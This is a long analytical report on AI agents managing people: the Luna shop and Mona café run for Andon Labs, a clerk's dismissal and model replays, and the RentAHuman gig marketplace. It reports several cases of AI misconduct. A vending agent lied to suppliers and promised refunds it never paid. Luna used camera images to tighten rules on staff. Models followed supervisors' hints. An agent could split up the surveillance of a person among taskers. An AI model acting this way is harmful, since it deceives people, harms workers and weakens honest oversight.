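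The two replays gave very different results. In every run, the model favored hiring the applicant with fifteen jobs, so swapping the model would not have helped. In the replay about the month of work, the outcome depended on which model was running or on chance. A model that wrongly approves such requests a third of the time has about a 70% chance of approving at least one of three. A firm with hundreds of employees could not rely on somebody noticing every wrong approval.

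### Lateness

Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before it hired anyone, according to TechFeed's Japanese summary of an article in The Decoder. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to fewer hours or dismissal.

Luna's staff then arrived late 27 times, but Luna never sent a formal warning. One employee wrote that they would be half an hour late and then stopped answering, and the shop opened an hour and a half late. Luna told the employee not to worry and to stay safe.

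One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. If the counts cover the same period, everyone else accounted for only ten late arrivals. At that rate, an employee would on average reach a third late arrival around the fourth shift, so a manager following the handbook would have sent a warning almost at once. Luna logged only 6 of the 17. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, said that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner.

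Some reports describe a stricter Luna. The Next Web says it issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, and Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* also mentions "escalating warnings". The reporters may have counted friendly reminders as warnings, or they may have credited Luna with the actions of Andon Labs' own staff, who had spoken to the employee several times, once to give a formal warning. The count of zero formal warnings from Luna is more specific, and it fits better with a manager that told people not to worry.

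Andon Labs blames Luna's limited memory, as the handbook had dropped out of the text the model could see. This is probably right but incomplete. A manager can tell without a handbook that being late for three shifts out of four is a problem, but noticing the pattern also takes memory. Luna learned of each late arrival in a separate message, on a separate day, from somebody who usually apologized, and "no worries" is a normal reply to most such messages on their own. Luna also had nothing that worked like the irritation a human manager would have felt by the fifth message.

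Leniency also seems to have played a part. Luna's records showed six late arrivals, twice the number in its own rule. Even after someone at Andon Labs referred it back to the handbook, Luna first proposed a milder step than dismissal.

### Lost rotas and messages at midnight

A shop manager also has to make sure that the shop is staffed. In April, probably on the day after the shop opened, Luna lost the rota and emailed every employee to ask whether anyone could come in. SFist says this happened on opening day, but The Next Web and Claw Times, a minor news site, say it was the day after, and Claw Times cites Business Insider, which was also SFist's source. Petersson found the timing ironic, because this was "the day it really should be on its toes". In *On Running a Real Business*, posted later that month, Luna listed changes to employees' schedules among the decisions it made without human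 approval.

Mona's staff, by contrast, heard from their manager too often. Mona often messages the baristas outside working hours, which PBS, the American public broadcaster, called "a workplace no-no in Sweden". Grzelczak said the messages came at all hours of the night. Mona also regularly asked him to pay for supplies himself. Nextgov reported that it once booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff.

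None of this looks malicious. Mona has no set working hours, and its program runs whenever something arrives, so it may message staff about oat milk at midnight. The operator could fix this in an afternoon by having the program hold messages to staff until the next shift. Keeping the rota in a shared calendar, outside the model's memory, would be a similarly easy fix. Andon Labs may have preferred to see whether Mona would solve these problems alone, which is a fair thing to test, but in the meantime Grzelczak gets messages outside working hours.

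The requests for money are harder to excuse. A barista who buys milk on the way to work is lending money to the employer, and depends on a forgetful manager to get it back. No barista was reported to have lost money this way. Still, the habit is strange in a manager that was giving pay rises, and it suggests that Mona gave less weight to the baristas' interests than to finishing the next task.

### Watching the staff

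Luna can look at still images from a security camera in the shop. It saw an employee using a phone during a slow hour, so it added stricter phone rules to the handbook, according to Moneywise and Claw Times, which cite an NBC News story. "We saw that, and thought, wow, it feels dystopian," Petersson said.

Strangely, the same manager punished nobody for 27 late arrivals. The most likely explanation is that the phone was visible in the image, and Luna could write a rule immediately without confronting anyone. To deal with lateness, Luna would have had to add up weeks of messages and then tell a particular person something unwelcome. The new phone rules presumably went into the handbook that Luna later lost track of, so they may have had little effect.

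The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of harm that AI has caused. Its entry on the shop, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), treats the surveillance as a direct harm to workers' rights and conditions. The entry judges facts already reported in the news and adds no new ones. "Direct harm" seems a little strong for a camera that many shops have anyway. But Luna is always available to look at the pictures, whereas a human owner would usually check them only after a theft.

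Experiments suggest that people mind being monitored more when software does it. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (2024), Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek report four experiments with about 1,200 participants in total. In two of them, people came up with ideas while either a person or an algorithm supposedly monitored them. Those under the algorithm complained more and did worse at the task. In the largest, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. They felt less free under an algorithm and were more inclined to resist it, but the difference shrank if the monitoring was meant to help them improve rather than grade them.

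Imagining a job for a few minutes is very different from having one, and a clerk who has seen Luna mistake an electrical cover for a coaster may not feel closely watched. The finding about purpose is still useful to an operator. Workers will probably most dislike monitoring that leads to new restrictions, which is how Luna used what it saw.

### What the workers say

A part-timer who had worked at the shop since it opened told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had", partly because his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". He wasn't unsettled by the dismissal of his colleague, whom he had found unreliable and strange to work with. He was more worried that Luna wasn't making money.

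Other accounts from San Francisco are similar. Perrigo's Time magazine article, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026), covered the dismissal. According to 凤凰网's *全球首例* (2026), a Chinese summary of that article, other employees called Luna a lenient manager and said it had told them not to worry too much about being late. The Hustle reports that both the employees and Andon Labs consider AI bosses "kind, but sometimes dumb".

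Grzelczak in Stockholm is the most critical. He thinks his salary is good, but says Mona doesn't respect his right to switch off from work at all. The difference between him and the clerks probably has more to do with the business than with the model. A clerk in a quiet shop can ignore an absent-minded boss for hours, but a barista has to deal with the boss's mistakes by meeting a driver before dawn or serving 150 guests without notice.

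Only a handful of people have worked for Luna or Mona, and those who talked to reporters still had their jobs at the time. The dismissed employee has not been named and doesn't seem to have spoken publicly. The human company behind the AI agent also guarantees the workers' pay and knows that journalists are watching, advantages that few people with an AI manager could count on.

### Algorithmic management in ordinary firms

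Algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers, was common well before anyone put a language model in charge of a shop. The best evidence of how common it is comes from an OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries, which Anna Milanez, Annikka Lemmens and Carla Ruggiu reported in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). They found that 90% of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

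These numbers are high partly because the definition is broad enough to include programs that assign shifts or track working hours. Very few of these firms would have had anything like an AI manager that hires people and talks to them. Still, the survey shows that software already arranges part of the day for many workers, with a human manager who can step in, and that Luna and Mona are an extreme version of this.

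The respondents were managers, who mostly liked the tools, and many said the tools improved their decisions. But 28% were concerned that it was unclear who was accountable if a tool made a wrong decision, 27% that they couldn't easily follow its logic, and 27% that it didn't adequately protect workers' health. These figures are notable because managers have reason to speak well of a system their firm has paid for, and workers might have been more critical.

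Workers don't always object to instructions from software. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (2022), by Bing Bai, Hengchen Dai and colleagues, describes an experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba. For 15 days, half of the workers received their lists of products to collect from a machine that supposedly used an algorithm, and the other half received them from a person. Both groups' lists followed the same rule. The workers with the machine rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation, a very large difference for a study of this kind, and collected products 16% to 18% faster.

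A likely reason is that people suspect a human of having favourites, while a machine that hands out lists doesn't seem capable of disliking anyone. The result may not apply to an AI manager like Luna, which chats with its staff, sends them emojis and can be persuaded to grant requests. If one clerk discovers that another got a pay rise just by asking, they will soon stop seeing the manager as impartial.

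The kind of decision probably matters too. In an online experiment, *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee asked people to judge decisions made by either an algorithm or a human manager. Participants considered the algorithm about as fair as the human at assigning and scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating performance, which they thought needed human judgement. The complaints about Mona are mostly about scheduling and messages, where people are fairly willing to accept software, but Grzelczak objects that Mona does these things badly.

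### Why a manager trained for profit might be harsher

Other AI managers may be less lenient with their staff than Luna. Luna runs on a general-purpose model that Andon Labs told to make a profit but did not train to make one. That instruction competes with everything the model learned in training, including a strong habit of helping whoever writes to it. This habit favors employees, who message Luna when they want a day off, because nobody messages it on behalf of the shop.

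Vending machine customers benefited from the same habit before employees did, as Andon Labs found in 2025. Anthropic noted that even in the second phase of Project Vend, when the office shop did better, nobody had specifically trained a model to be a shopkeeper. Another, simpler reason at the café is that Mona had instructions to be friendly and easygoing.

A developer could change this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score were the shop's bank balance after a year, training would push the model towards whatever raised the balance. Some of Luna's kindness would survive, because replacing a clerk who quits takes time and money, and a graduation day is a cheap way to keep one. The rest would tend to disappear. Workers who can't easily find another job would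 be most at risk, since they are the least likely to leave if the manager treats them badly.

Existing models are evidently not agreeable to everyone they deal with in some settings. In Andon Labs' vending simulation, which measures success in money, an AI agent promised customers refunds that it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get a better deal, according to PBS. The simulation had no staff, so this is only indirect evidence of how such a model would treat employees. The model may also have guessed that the suppliers weren't real.

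Better memory would make Luna stricter even if its goals stayed the same. If it had remembered the handbook and logged all 17 late arrivals, the rule would have required a warning within the first few shifts. Some of the leniency employees have received is due to a technical fault, which developers are working hard to fix for reasons unrelated to shop staff.

Operators also have a financial reason to want a stricter manager. The shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in its first five months, according to 凤凰网. (The Hustle reports that the shop was "down $62k" after four months, but this probably confuses the remaining balance with the loss.) Petersson thought lenient management and poor business judgement might both have contributed, and said future models could improve with training on more business situations. Leniency probably accounts for only a small part of the loss, since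 five months' rent comes to $37,500. But an owner might get a stricter manager just by updating the model, which would be easier than renegotiating the lease.

It is unclear whether newer models are already stricter. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model behind Luna at the time of the dismissal, while TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8. By December, a photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* showed Claude Fable 5.2 on the screen at the shop's counter. Andon Labs could test this fairly easily by sending the old graduation request to Fable 5.2 and to a model trained on shop profits, then counting how often each approves it.

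## What happens when AI agents hire people one task at a time?

Andon Labs pays Luna's and Mona's employees even when no customers come in. An AI agent can also hire a stranger for a single errand through an online marketplace. The best known is RentAHuman, which Patricia Tani and the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched on February 1, 2026. Hundreds of thousands of people have signed up to work there, but few of them seem to have earned anything, and many of the clients are people rather than AI agents.

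### From profile to payment

Suppose an AI agent needs to hire someone to check whether a new bakery has opened. People first create profiles on RentAHuman with their location, skills and hourly rate, according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026). A developer connects the agent to the site through an API or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving language models tools. The agent can then search the profiles by place, skill and price.

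If the AI agent finds a good match near the bakery, it messages that person. Otherwise it posts a "bounty", a public listing with instructions, a price and the number of people wanted, and picks from those who apply. The site holds the client's money in escrow, so neither side can spend it until the job is finished. The tasker goes to the bakery, takes a photo that records the time and place, and uploads it. The client then checks the photo and releases the payment, and an AI agent can do both without a person looking.

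Vague instructions can spoil a task from the start. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes an early listing that offered $5 for photos of things an AI would find "fascinating or confusing". A tasker can't know in advance whether a photo will qualify, and the client may not know either.

A genuine photo can also be ambiguous. Closed shutters at 9 a.m. might mean that the bakery hasn't opened for business yet or just that it opens at 10. A human client might phone the tasker and ask what is written on the door. An AI agent might do the same, but it might also reject the photo or misread it, as Luna misread the electrical cover in the shop. RentAHuman's current homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, tells clients to confirm, before they pay, that the work is exactly what they requested. The client therefore both writes the instructions and judges whether the tasker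 followed them.

Escrow protects only people whom the client has selected. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reports that one of its two independent researchers applied for a task on the site to follow an Instagram page. The researcher followed the page and sent a screenshot, but the client never accepted the application or paid. Doing the work before being accepted was a little rash, but the median listing had 29 applications, so applicants have a reason to start early.

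It is unclear whom a tasker could complain to. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that people affected by an AI agent's actions need their own ways to object and get redress, separate from those available to whoever started the agent. At RentAHuman, Liteplo and Tani were still sorting out payment errors by hand in March, according to Becher. The company's page in Y Combinator's directory, *RentAHuman*, lists a team of three, or one person for every 260,000 profiles.

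### Sign-ups and work done

The site had 130 applicants after its first night and reported 539,000 registered workers by February 20. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a July legal commentary, puts the number at more than 776,000. The homepage now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, so growth has probably slowed a lot since the summer.

Many of these profiles don't represent anyone looking for work. In February Christopher Helm, a business informatics researcher, discovered that anyone could read the site's internal data without a password, and downloaded 500,000 profiles. More than 400,000 were duplicates, and two thirds of the rest were blank, so at most about 33,000 had any details filled in. Eva Wolfangel reported this in the German newspaper Die Zeit, according to *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a summary by Artificial Studio, which sells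 AI tools.

Even people with genuine profiles may be unable to use them. The Iranian attorney who wrote the JURIST commentary signed up out of curiosity and learned during registration that bounties were not available in Iran.

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, earned nothing in two days of looking for work on RentAHuman, as he wrote in *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), reprinted in Ars Technica. He asked for only $5 an hour and heard from nobody, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He applied to listen to a podcast and tweet about it for $10, and got no reply. An AI agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of a start-up, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. Finally, he agreed to put up flyers for 50 cents each. His contact moved the pickup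 point while he was in a taxi, which he presumably paid for himself, and the flyers weren't ready when he reached the new one.

The trial lasted only two days, in the site's second week, but other early reports are similar. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that a $40 parcel pickup attracted 30 applicants but nobody completed it. Some tasks did get done. A man in Tokyo held up a poster at the Shibuya crossing saying that an AI had hired him to hold it, and Futurism found that holding signs in public had become the site's standard job.

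The company's latest figure for completed jobs seems to be from March, when Becher reported Tani's total of more than 5,500. That is less than one job per hundred profiles at the time. It also conflicts with Helm's data, which showed zero bookings on every profile. Both may be right, because the site's software treats direct bookings separately from bounties, and the counter Helm saw may have left out bounties. Helm also contacted hundreds of users and found none who had received a job. If Tani's total is correct, the jobs probably went to a small group of people.

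The jobs may also have been tiny. A single listing can ask for 500 people to follow a social-media account for $1 each, which could count as one job or as 500. On February 20, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 publicly visible listings, which offered 12,049 places in total, exactly the number of bounties advertised on the homepage. The 11,300 bounties that Becher mentions in March are probably places too, so there was much more competition for each separate task than the figures of 590,000 workers and 11,300 bounties suggest.

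Clients had filled only 295 of the 12,049 places, and another table in the paper implies even fewer. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no worker. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that many clients took the work and closed the listing without paying, as seems to have happened with the Instagram task. But some clients may have lost interest or hired someone elsewhere, and one unpaid test can't show which explanation is more common.

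RentAHuman was still making money. In his Y Combinator profile, Liteplo claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. Fees on one-off errands don't normally recur, so most of this probably came from the $9.99 monthly subscription for verified workers. About 2,000 subscribers would account for all of it. Even if every filled place had paid the median price of $25, clients would have spent only about $7,400, and the site would have kept only part of that. Some of the people Helm contacted had subscribed hoping that AI agents would see their profiles more often. In its first weeks, the site may well have earned more from people looking for work than from clients.

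### How many of the clients are AI agents?

Somebody has to connect each AI agent to the site, so a person is always involved at some point. A person who tells an AI agent to find someone to hold a sign is using it as a go-between. If the person only asks for more customers, and the agent decides to hire a sign holder, the agent is much closer to being the client.

The public data don't distinguish between these cases, but they show how each listing reached the site. Of the 303 listings, 204 came through the ordinary website, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP, so about a third came from software. Only 28 accounts posted those 99 listings, and five of them posted nearly half. After the first week, the share from software fell to 24%.

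Mehta and Deshkumar call their one third a lower bound, because a program can also operate a website. It is a lower bound for software in general, but as an estimate of AI clients it could be too low or too high, because a person can post through the API with a short script that contains no AI.

Some accounts were certainly automated. One posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, and another asked for results to be sent to an address that works only on the poster's own computer. But a program that posts from a list can look the same whether a person or a language model wrote the list. The listing most likely to have been written by an AI offered $90 for the design of a robot companion's shell, including screw positions, and included the line "I need a body." Even so, a person could have asked a chatbot to write in that voice.

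The most famous AI client, Memeothy, looks even more doubtful. Three people who had said publicly that it hired them told Wolfangel that they had approached it themselves and made the deals in messages on X, not on RentAHuman. When Die Zeit contacted Memeothy through the site, it took more than a week to reply, much longer than software would normally need.

Rogers found that human founders seeking to promote their start-ups were closely directing the supposedly autonomous AI agents he dealt with. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, people also write some of the requests without any AI agent. So most clients in the early weeks were probably people, some of them acting through an AI agent. AI agents have become much more capable since February and may now make up a larger share of clients, but the homepage now also invites human customers to post any task they like.

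Taskers have even less information than researchers do about whether a client is a person or software. The site labelled the client as "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came from software.

### Harmful tasks

Mehta and Deshkumar also estimated that 51 of the 303 listings, or about 17%, could harm someone. These included account fraud, impersonation, fake social-media engagement and gathering information about places or people. Two coders independently marked whether each listing was a security concern, then discussed the 24 on which they disagreed. If they still couldn't agree, they counted the listing as harmless.

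The 17% figure is less reliable than it looks. The paper's breakdown by type adds up to only 35 listings, or 12%, and the gap has no obvious explanation. Seven of those 35 asked people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. These calls were a nuisance for whoever answered, but they seem to pose little danger, and leaving them out lowers the share from 12% to 9%. Both coders also flagged a request to bring someone a cold soft drink outside a venue in Barcelona at 7:30 p.m. Artificial Studio gives a similar request for a Coke as an example of a meaningless task.

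The paper reports strong agreement between its two coders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Two coders who each flagged 17% of the listings at random would agree on about 72% of them. The paper's coders agreed on 92%, so kappa should be about (0.92 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or roughly 0.7. That is still decent agreement, but it is lower than the reported figure.

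Other listings were plainly attempts at fraud, and the site seemed to have no moderation. Mehta and Deshkumar report that seven simple screening rules would have caught all 51 harmful listings with one false alarm. But they wrote the rules after reading the listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones.

AI clients probably don't make this problem worse. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelance site, involved abuse. The only direct evidence they found on RentAHuman was of misuse by people. They describe the evidence for an AI agent exceeding its owner's wishes as only suggestive, and they found no case of an outsider hijacking one.

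### Seeing one piece of a plan

Some harmful tasks look ordinary to the person who does them. A tasker hired to phone a library about its opening hours sees a phone number, a question and a price. The instructions would be the same whether the client was updating a map or planning a burglary, so only someone who knows about the rest of the job can tell which it is.

The JURIST commentary describes a hypothetical AI agent that has to learn a private person's daily routine and divides the work among strangers, who each observe one ordinary fact. None of them follows anyone, so none has much reason to refuse. Criminals could always divide up work this way, but they had to recruit each helper and keep track of the results, whereas an AI agent could write hundreds of these tasks in minutes.

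Asking the client about the purpose may not help either. A dishonest client can tell an AI agent to give a harmless reason, and an honest agent may know only part of the plan. Who would be liable, from the user to the tasker, is also unsettled.

The same problem affects innocent mistakes. Mona's baristas could object to the 120 eggs because they knew the café had no stove. A tasker paid to carry the eggs from a wholesaler to the door would have had no reason to object. An AI-run business that replaced its employees with taskers would lose much of the error-checking that employees provide, because nobody would stay long enough to know what was normal.

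The platform can spot a pattern more easily than any tasker because it can see everything an account has posted, but someone would have to review those posts. Taskers can't even rely on the client's name, since one account used three names across its 20 listings.

### Compared with older crowdwork

In crowdwork, a website distributes small jobs among many people. The best-known marketplace is Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people work online for a fixed price per job. Gray and Suri's *Ghost Work* (2019) describes Joan, a Houston woman who makes some of her best money on Mechanical Turk by labelling pictures that social-media users have flagged as offensive.

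Joan would recognise most of what happens on RentAHuman. Taskers earn money by the piece, and nobody pays them for the time they spend looking for work. If each of the 29 applications for a typical listing takes five minutes, the applicants together spend nearly two and a half unpaid hours competing for a $25 job. The client decides whether the work is good enough, and a worker who disagrees has few options.

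People could do 92% of RentAHuman's February tasks remotely, although the site advertises itself as a way to give AI a body. The other tasks included parcel pickups and deliveries, which people have long been able to arrange through other apps.

Software has posted jobs on Mechanical Turk for years, but a person normally wrote the question and decided what to do with the answers. An AI agent can now write the task, choose the tasker, judge the proof and plan the next errand from the result. This removes the people who might have noticed that an instruction made no sense. An agent can also pester a tasker with almost no effort. Rogers received ten messages in a day about some flowers, which few human clients would bother to write.

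Tani told WIRED that people would love to have a "clanker", slang for a robot, as a boss, because it wouldn't yell or play office politics. The Alibaba warehouse workers who thought a machine's lists were fairer might partly agree with her. But they already had jobs, and the machine only gave them lists of products to collect. On RentAHuman, the client also decides whether workers get any work and whether they are paid for it.

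Clients can get much better assurances than taskers about who they are dealing with. Prolific, a crowdwork site that researchers use for surveys and experiments, checks participants' identity documents. If Prolific finds that an AI agent answered a client's survey, it gives the client twice the cost back in credit, according to its page *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*. RentAHuman already records whether a listing came through its website or from software, and it could offer taskers a much weaker assurance by showing them this.

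### Rivals and established sites

Several other services offer people to AI agents. Glama, a directory of tools for AI agents, lists RentHuman, a similarly named rival whose workers speak Russian. RentHuman adds a 20% fee to the worker's pay, and the worker receives nothing until the client approves the work. Glama's *mcp-humanpages* listing describes a service with 36 tools for finding, hiring and managing people. *Pay Humans* offers AI agents that register $50 of free credit for work such as a legal review. Y Combinator's *Humwork* promises to connect a stuck AI agent with an expert, such as a senior engineer or a lawyer, in under 30 seconds.

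These services are cheap to set up, so their number is weak evidence of demand. Humwork's idea seems the most promising, because an AI agent stuck on a programming problem has an obvious reason to ask an expert for help, as does its owner to pay for it. The expert can also ask about the problem before answering, which should avoid some of the trouble with vague instructions.

AI agents can reach some established sites too. MCP Playground's *human-dispatch-mcp* describes a connector that sends tasks to either RentAHuman or Mechanical Turk. It uses Mechanical Turk's test mode by default and needs an Amazon account's access keys, so Amazon presumably sees an ordinary client. An outside developer made the connector, so it doesn't show that Amazon has invited AI agents as clients. Mehta and Deshkumar rate the freelance sites Fiverr and Upwork as only partly set up for software clients.

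An AI agent may not need a special marketplace to hire people. Luna found its painters on Yelp and its clerks on Indeed, where people were already looking for work and had no particular interest in AI.

### Data collection and a laundromat

RentAHuman has since moved towards steadier customers. In its Y Combinator launch post, the company describes collecting data for AI and robotics companies, including recordings of household chores for training robots. Its homepage also offers user testing, design comparisons and a planner for sign-holding campaigns, with a map of foot traffic in San Francisco. Tasks are still usually short, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026), an Argentine news report from October.

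This may be a better business than errands for AI agents. A robotics company that needs thousands of videos of people folding towels has money, knows what it wants, and can use workers almost anywhere. It is also a fairly ordinary crowdwork client, even if an AI agent handles the recruiting. The move counts somewhat against Artificial Studio's claim that the site was a scheme to resell a valuable web address. That claim relies partly on a post, possibly a joke, in which Liteplo called the site potentially "the most profitable domain trade of the decade".

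The company also mentions an "AI-managed laundromat", one of several experiments meant to show how AI agents hire workers, spend money and recover from failures. The company does not give the laundromat's address, revenue or number of staff, and no outside reporter seems to have described visiting it, so it is unclear how much the AI agent manages.

A laundromat is a sensible choice for such a test, because customers do most of the work and an AI agent could hire taskers to clean the floor or empty the lint filters. The agent would have more trouble helping a customer whose clothes were locked inside a broken machine, since the customer would want help at once and a bounty might attract 30 applicants without anyone turning up. Y Combinator's *Parametric* describes a separate company in San Francisco, also called Parametric, that wants robots to do the work in its own laundromat, including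 the folding. The company was also advertising a job for a person, at $60,000 to $90,000 a year.

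## Who really decides when a person supervises an AI manager?

In every reported disagreement about staff between Luna, the AI manager at Andon Market, and people at Andon Labs, the people have made the final decision. That includes the dismissal reported in the news in August 2026, when Luna proposed a warning and its supervisors pressed it to reconsider. But supervisors can only step in like this on a few decisions, and an AI manager can make hundreds in a day. People also tend to check a machine less carefully once it is usually right.

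### The dismissal, step by step

The shop dismissed the clerk who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts while Luna lost track of its own attendance rule. On one of those days the clerk was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late, according to TechFeed.

Barmann also reports that the clerk asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew its approval, but the clerk bought them anyway. When the clerk announced another trip to the store, Luna wrote "STOP", because nobody else was there to watch the shop. Luna could evidently object to something while it was happening, but it didn't follow up afterwards.

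Eventually an Andon Labs staff member told Luna to run "a deep memory search" for its rules and, according to TechFeed, for the grounds for dismissal. The staff member also asked Luna to think about whether the clerk was "really the right fit", according to The Star. *AI-Informed Dismissal* (Corbeels, 2026) says Luna found the rule and proposed a formal warning, while TechFeed says it proposed only a verbal one. A manager then told Luna about earlier offline conversations with the clerk and asked it to assess the clerk's fit for the job.

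Luna now went through the whole record, listed the lateness, the spending, the ignored instructions and the clerk's general unreliability, and recommended dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to 凤凰网, this apparently happened in July, a few weeks before the company announced it on August 14.

None of the reports describes anyone ordering Luna to dismiss the clerk. But a shop manager whose boss keeps asking whether an employee is right for the job can tell what the boss thinks. Developers train language models to respond to cues like this, so Luna probably responded too. Barmann felt that people had led Luna to its decision, which seems right. Andon Labs partly concedes this, calling the dismissal "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". "Remind" fits the request to look up the handbook well enough, but it understates what the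 manager wrote after Luna had proposed a warning.

### Who had warned the clerk?

The reports that say Luna warned the clerk for months either relay Business Insider, as Pandey (2026) does in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, or draw partly on Time, as Ynet does. They conflict with Andon Labs, which counted no formal warnings from Luna, and with Goryachev (2026), who writes in *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule* that Luna let every late shift pass without one. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, a staff member told Luna that there had been previous warnings. TechFeed adds that these included a written one.

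Andon Labs' own staff probably gave the formal warnings, so the fact that apparently changed Luna's mind probably came from them too. Luna had no record of offline conversations and had to take the manager's word for them. The manager was very probably telling the truth, but Luna would likely have made the same recommendation if the manager had been mistaken or had simply wanted the clerk gone. Andon Labs could test this by replaying the conversation with a false claim about earlier warnings and checking whether any model asks for proof.

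The clerk also had two sets of bosses. Andon Labs had formally warned the clerk about lateness, while Luna, who ran the shop day to day, was telling the clerk not to worry about it. The clerk could reasonably have wondered whose word counted. The dismissal showed that Andon Labs had the final say, but it would have been fairer to make this clear earlier, for instance by having staff tell Luna about the warning on the day they gave it.

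### The seven-model replay

Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with seven models, three times each. According to TechFeed, four of the models recommended dismissal in all three runs, and more capable models did so more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it, and Andon Labs did not explain why.

With only three runs per model, a model that recommended dismissal half the time would still recommend it in all three runs in one case out of eight. It wouldn't be surprising if one of the seven models looked unanimous by luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for four. The finding that Luna's recommendation was not a quirk of one model is therefore fairly solid. The trend with capability is less certain because it rests on seven models and an unstated method of ranking them.

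After someone on X predicted that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wouldn't fire anyone, Andon Labs also tested that model and found that it recommended dismissal in 20% of runs. Critics had called GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it agreed too readily with its users. The person writing to it at that point was a manager hinting at dismissal, and a sycophantic model should have agreed, so TechFeed's suggestion that the result fits the pattern isn't obviously right. Perhaps GPT-4o was sympathetic to the clerk instead, or it may just have missed the hint.

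The replay also can't show whether any model would have acted unprompted, because Andon Labs presumably started from the saved conversation, in which staff had already raised the subject. A more informative version would give each model only the handbook and the attendance record. Another would have the manager say that the clerk was having a hard time and deserved a second chance. If the same four models then recommended keeping the clerk, they would mostly be agreeing with whoever was supervising them.

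### Did an AI fire a worker?

Time ran a headline that Claude had been put in charge of human workers "and Fired One". The full title of *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, ends with "Leading to Financial Losses". This reads as if the dismissal caused the losses, but the shop had already been losing money on rent and wages for months. An AI wrote the entry's summary, and the site warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view.

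Legally, only Andon Labs could end the clerk's employment. The more useful question is who could have produced a different result, and people at Andon Labs certainly could have. Luna recommended dismissal but also gave them the alternative of a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan, and they chose dismissal.

Luna's influence is harder to judge, because nobody knows what would have happened if it had kept recommending a warning. The search for a replacement gives some idea. Luna wanted to hire the applicant with more than 15 previous jobs, and staff responded by describing the dismissed clerk's behaviour again. In replays, this led the models to ask for references first in 18 of 21 runs. Luna couldn't reach any of the applicant's referees, but it arranged a paid trial shift and recommended hiring anyway, as the models did in 17 of 21 replays. Andon Labs then changed the rules,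 requiring at least one referee to vouch for the applicant, which ended the matter.

"AI recommends firing worker after managers press it" would have been a more accurate headline, but the original has some merit. Luna had the authority to recommend dismissal and gave reasons that most people would accept. Andon Labs said it hadn't been sure that current models would make such a decision, and the replay with GPT-5.6 Terra suggests that this doubt was reasonable. In April Luna had written in *On Running a Real Business* that it could "technically" fire people, but would first work with anyone who was struggling. Its initial proposal, a warning, was consistent with that.

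The Next Web goes further and claims that every important decision so far has followed a human prompt. That is true only if the original instruction to open a shop counts as a prompt. Luna chose the stock and picked its first employees largely by itself, and those choices probably mattered more to the business than the decision about one clerk's job. Luna acted on its own when it had a task to finish but needed prompting to notice that something was wrong.

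The claim that this was a first also needs qualifying. Tangermann's *Amazon Used An AI to Automatically Fire Low-Productivity Workers* reports, based on documents obtained by The Verge, that Amazon used a computer system to track and dismiss hundreds of warehouse workers for missing productivity targets. Not every decision came from the system, but some of those dismissals probably received less human attention than that of the clerk in San Francisco. Andon Market may still be the first case in which a language model managing a shop gave its own reasons for a dismissal.

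The AI agent was more lenient than the people supervising it, the reverse of the usual worry that a supervisor will approve a harsh machine's decisions without thinking. A manager who already wants to dismiss someone could keep adding hints until the AI agent agrees, then present the dismissal as the conclusion of a neutral system. There is no sign that Andon Labs intended anything like this, and it published the exchange, which most employers wouldn't do.

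### Forms of oversight

Human oversight means that a person can check, change or stop an AI agent's decision. An operator can arrange it in several ways, and Andon Labs has used at least three.

Under approval before action, the AI agent proposes an action and waits for a person's decision. Luna's larger purchases work like this, and so did the dismissal. Approval prevents harm that would be hard to undo, but every proposal has to wait for somebody to read it, so a café that needed approval to order milk would sometimes run out.

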